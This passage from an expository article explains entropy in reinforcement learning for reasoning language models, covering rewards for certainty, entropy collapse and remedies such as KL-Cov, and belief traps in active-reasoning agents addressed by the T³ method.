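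Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, got worse from the start. This conflicts with the results of Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose six models had all been trained to follow instructions too, but generally improved. They mostly trained their models on the test questions, which may explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

Zhang and colleagues also blended the weights of an instruction-trained model with those of its base version to vary the initial entropy. Blends that started at 0.489 or more on their scale improved, while those that started at 0.436 or less gained little or nothing. Models that are already fairly certain seem to gain little from becoming more certain.

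For Qwen2.5-3B, the early gain was almost entirely a matter of format. Before training, it got 291 of the MATH500 answers right, but wrote 31 of them in a form that the test didn't accept. After 20 steps it got 289 right, all but one in the correct form. After 40 steps only 261 were right. (The paper gives this last total as 235, which is actually the number of wrong answers.)

The later decline seems to come from the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". A model tends to be uncertain where such words occur, because it might revise what it has written. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy where models use connecting words and where they check or correct their work. A reward for certainty discourages both the connecting words and the checking. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of words such as "but" and "wait" fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps.

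One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and the harm. The problem is to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training with an entropy reward, it found the answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it made an error in the final addition, answered −5x + 3 and didn't check.

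How much a model gains from less checking may depend on how long its answers can be. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500, where answers were limited to 3,072 tokens. On AIME, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, it rose from 50.0% to 61.5% after 20 steps and then fell to 30.8%. AIME has few questions, so its scores are noisy, but the drop is large.

Researchers have continued to work on rewards of this kind, for example in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026).

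### Entropy collapse under ordinary rewards

Models can also become too certain when the reward does depend on being right. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer to a mathematics or coding problem. The model's entropy falls as a side effect of this training, usually very quickly, which researchers call entropy collapse. Only this side effect makes the model resemble an agent that minimises expected surprise, since the training does not reward it for avoiding surprise.

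Collapse limits learning because the program can check only answers that the model produces. Suppose the model writes a group of eight answers to each question, and each answer has a 5% chance of using a better method. The method then appears at least once in 34% of groups. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the method appears in only 0.8% of groups, and training may never reward it. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO, because no answer beats the group's average.

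In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Over runs of 2,400 steps, on average 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 steps. The last two thirds of training accounted for less than 7% of the improvement.

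They found that a simple curve fits the relation between the score R and the entropy H:

R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. H is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and the score reaches its maximum, b − a. Suppose a is 10 and b is 60. As entropy falls from 1 to 0.1, the score rises from about 33 to 49. Reducing entropy from 0.1 to zero adds only about one more point.

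The curve, fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, predicted their scores over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point on average. Three training algorithms gave the same curve. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other models or other kinds of training data have found different patterns, so the curve is not a general law. The fit also doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. Scores could level off partly because a model has learned most of what it can from the problems.

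### Why the policy narrows

Under simplifying assumptions, Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy at each training step is roughly

−η × Cov(log probability of a choice, advantage of that choice)

where η is the learning rate and the advantage is how much better the choice did than average. Entropy therefore falls when the model's likely choices are also the ones that earn rewards.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and its only alternative 10%, an entropy of 0.47 bits. Raising the likely token to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits, while raising the rare token to 15% increases it to 0.61 bits. A model that starts out reasonably good at a task mostly gets rewards for what it already tends to do, so its entropy keeps falling. This is sensible at first, but the model later becomes too certain to discover that something else works better.

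*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse are also more poorly calibrated, so their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right. If so, a collapsed model's confidence is a poor signal for deciding when to explore.

### Entropy bonuses and other remedies

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Bonuses with a weight of 0.0001 or 0.001 made little difference, and one of 0.01 made the entropy grow out of control. A weight of 0.005 kept the entropy steady, but the model did no better than without the bonus. Penalising the model for drifting from its original version also kept the entropy steady, but made the scores worse.

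These failures suggest that variety has little value in itself. A plain bonus encourages a model to be unsure everywhere, even during a routine calculation. *Reasoning with Exploration* proposes a more selective bonus, which increases a token's advantage according to how uncertain the model was at that point. The bonus is capped so that it can't reverse the direction of the update. Training treats it as a fixed number, so the model gets no direct incentive to become more uncertain, but it learns more from the uncertain steps in its successful answers.

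Cui and colleagues instead limit updates on the few tokens that reduce entropy most. In one model's first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, while their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the model's predictions at the tokens with the highest covariance.

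They compared both with clip-higher, an existing technique. GRPO normally stops raising a token's probability once an update has increased it by 20%. This hardly matters for a token at 90%, but a token at 1% can only reach about 1.2%. Clip-higher raises the limit to 28%, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise slightly more. The table gives average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems.

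| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The larger model gained most on the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME questions, KL-Cov raised its score from 21.8% to 36.8%. When plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy was still more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. Clip-higher also raised entropy early on, but training later became unstable.

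Unlike a model rewarded for certainty, these models benefit from trying unusual answers because a program checks the results. The remedies preserve the chance of a discovery, but they can't help a model find a method it has almost no chance of producing.

### Belief traps

In active reasoning, a model has to seek more information instead of answering in one go. For example, it might guess a hidden number from feedback on earlier guesses, or solve a puzzle by asking yes-or-no questions. In these tasks, language models often start to repeat themselves or ask uninformative questions.

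Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, explain this with what they call a belief trap region. They measure an agent's distance from the solution by

Ψ = −log(probability the agent gives to the true answer)

which is the surprise the agent would feel on being told the truth. A belief trap region is a set of beliefs that the agent doesn't leave once it has entered, and in which Ψ is expected to stay the same or grow with each further question.

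Their explanation assumes that the further an agent is from the truth, the more it misinterprets the replies it gets. Suppose a good question would bring a perfect reasoner half a bit closer, and the agent's own errors set it back by a fifth of its current distance. At 1 bit from the truth, the agent gains 0.5 bits and loses 0.2, so it makes progress. At 4 bits, it loses 0.8, so it ends the turn further away. The gain and loss are equal at 2.5 bits. Beyond that distance, a mistaken picture of the problem leads to a poor question, the agent misreads the reply, and its next question is worse still. In tests on one task, two Qwen models made larger errors when they were further from the truth, as the explanation requires.

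The simulated bacterium's bad bootstrap is similar, except that the bacterium interpreted its observations correctly. These language models are rewarded for solving the problem, not for avoiding surprise, but a trapped model may resemble the lamp agent by continuing to ask questions whose answers it could have predicted.

Traps also distort what an agent learns from training. If the only reward comes at the end, an episode with two excellent questions followed by thirty useless ones counts as a failure, and the algorithm may make the excellent questions less likely. Zou and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, this happens to a question asked Δ steps before the agent enters the trap if

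the drop in estimated value per wasted step > Δ / L

where L is the number of wasted steps. For a question two steps before the trap, a drop of more than 0.2 is enough with ten wasted steps, and a drop of more than 0.05 is enough with forty.

The remedy, T³, ends a training episode when the agent has stopped making progress. When the agent guesses numbers, the episode ends if a guess contradicts earlier feedback. When it identifies a hidden logic circuit, the episode ends after three questions in a row that rule nothing out. In the puzzles, the episode ends after five "unknown" replies in a row.

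Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Each pair of numbers gives the score without T³, then with it. Scores are percentages, except for the puzzles, where they measure overlap with the correct explanation from 0 to 100.

| Task | Before training | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying circuits | 12.5 | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
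| Guessing numbers | 20.9 | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Solving puzzles | 19.5 | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
| Estimating film preferences | 23.7 | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommending films | 27.7 | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

T³ improved every score in the table, though some only slightly. The last row shows that, without T³, all three algorithms made the model worse at recommending films than it had been before training. With T³, the model did better than before training. T³ also reduced the number of tokens used in training by up to a third. Smaller and weaker models benefited less, possibly because they fall into traps so early that there is little useful questioning to learn from.

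Part of the improvement comes from shorter episodes. In the circuit task, ending episodes at random with a 10% chance at each step raised PPO's score from 61.7% to 69.0%, nearly half the gain from T³. A 50% chance cut the score to 13.2%, because most episodes ended before the agent could learn anything.

The stopping rules also rely on information that a trapped agent doesn't have or fails to use. In the number-guessing and circuit-identification tasks, a program keeps an exact list of the remaining possibilities. In the film tasks, the main version of the rule compares the agent's estimate with the user's true preferences and ends the episode when the estimate gets worse twice in a row. Zou and colleagues had some success with rules that don't need the true answer. But T³ works only during training. It makes an agent less likely to learn bad questioning habits, but can't free one that gets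 trapped later.
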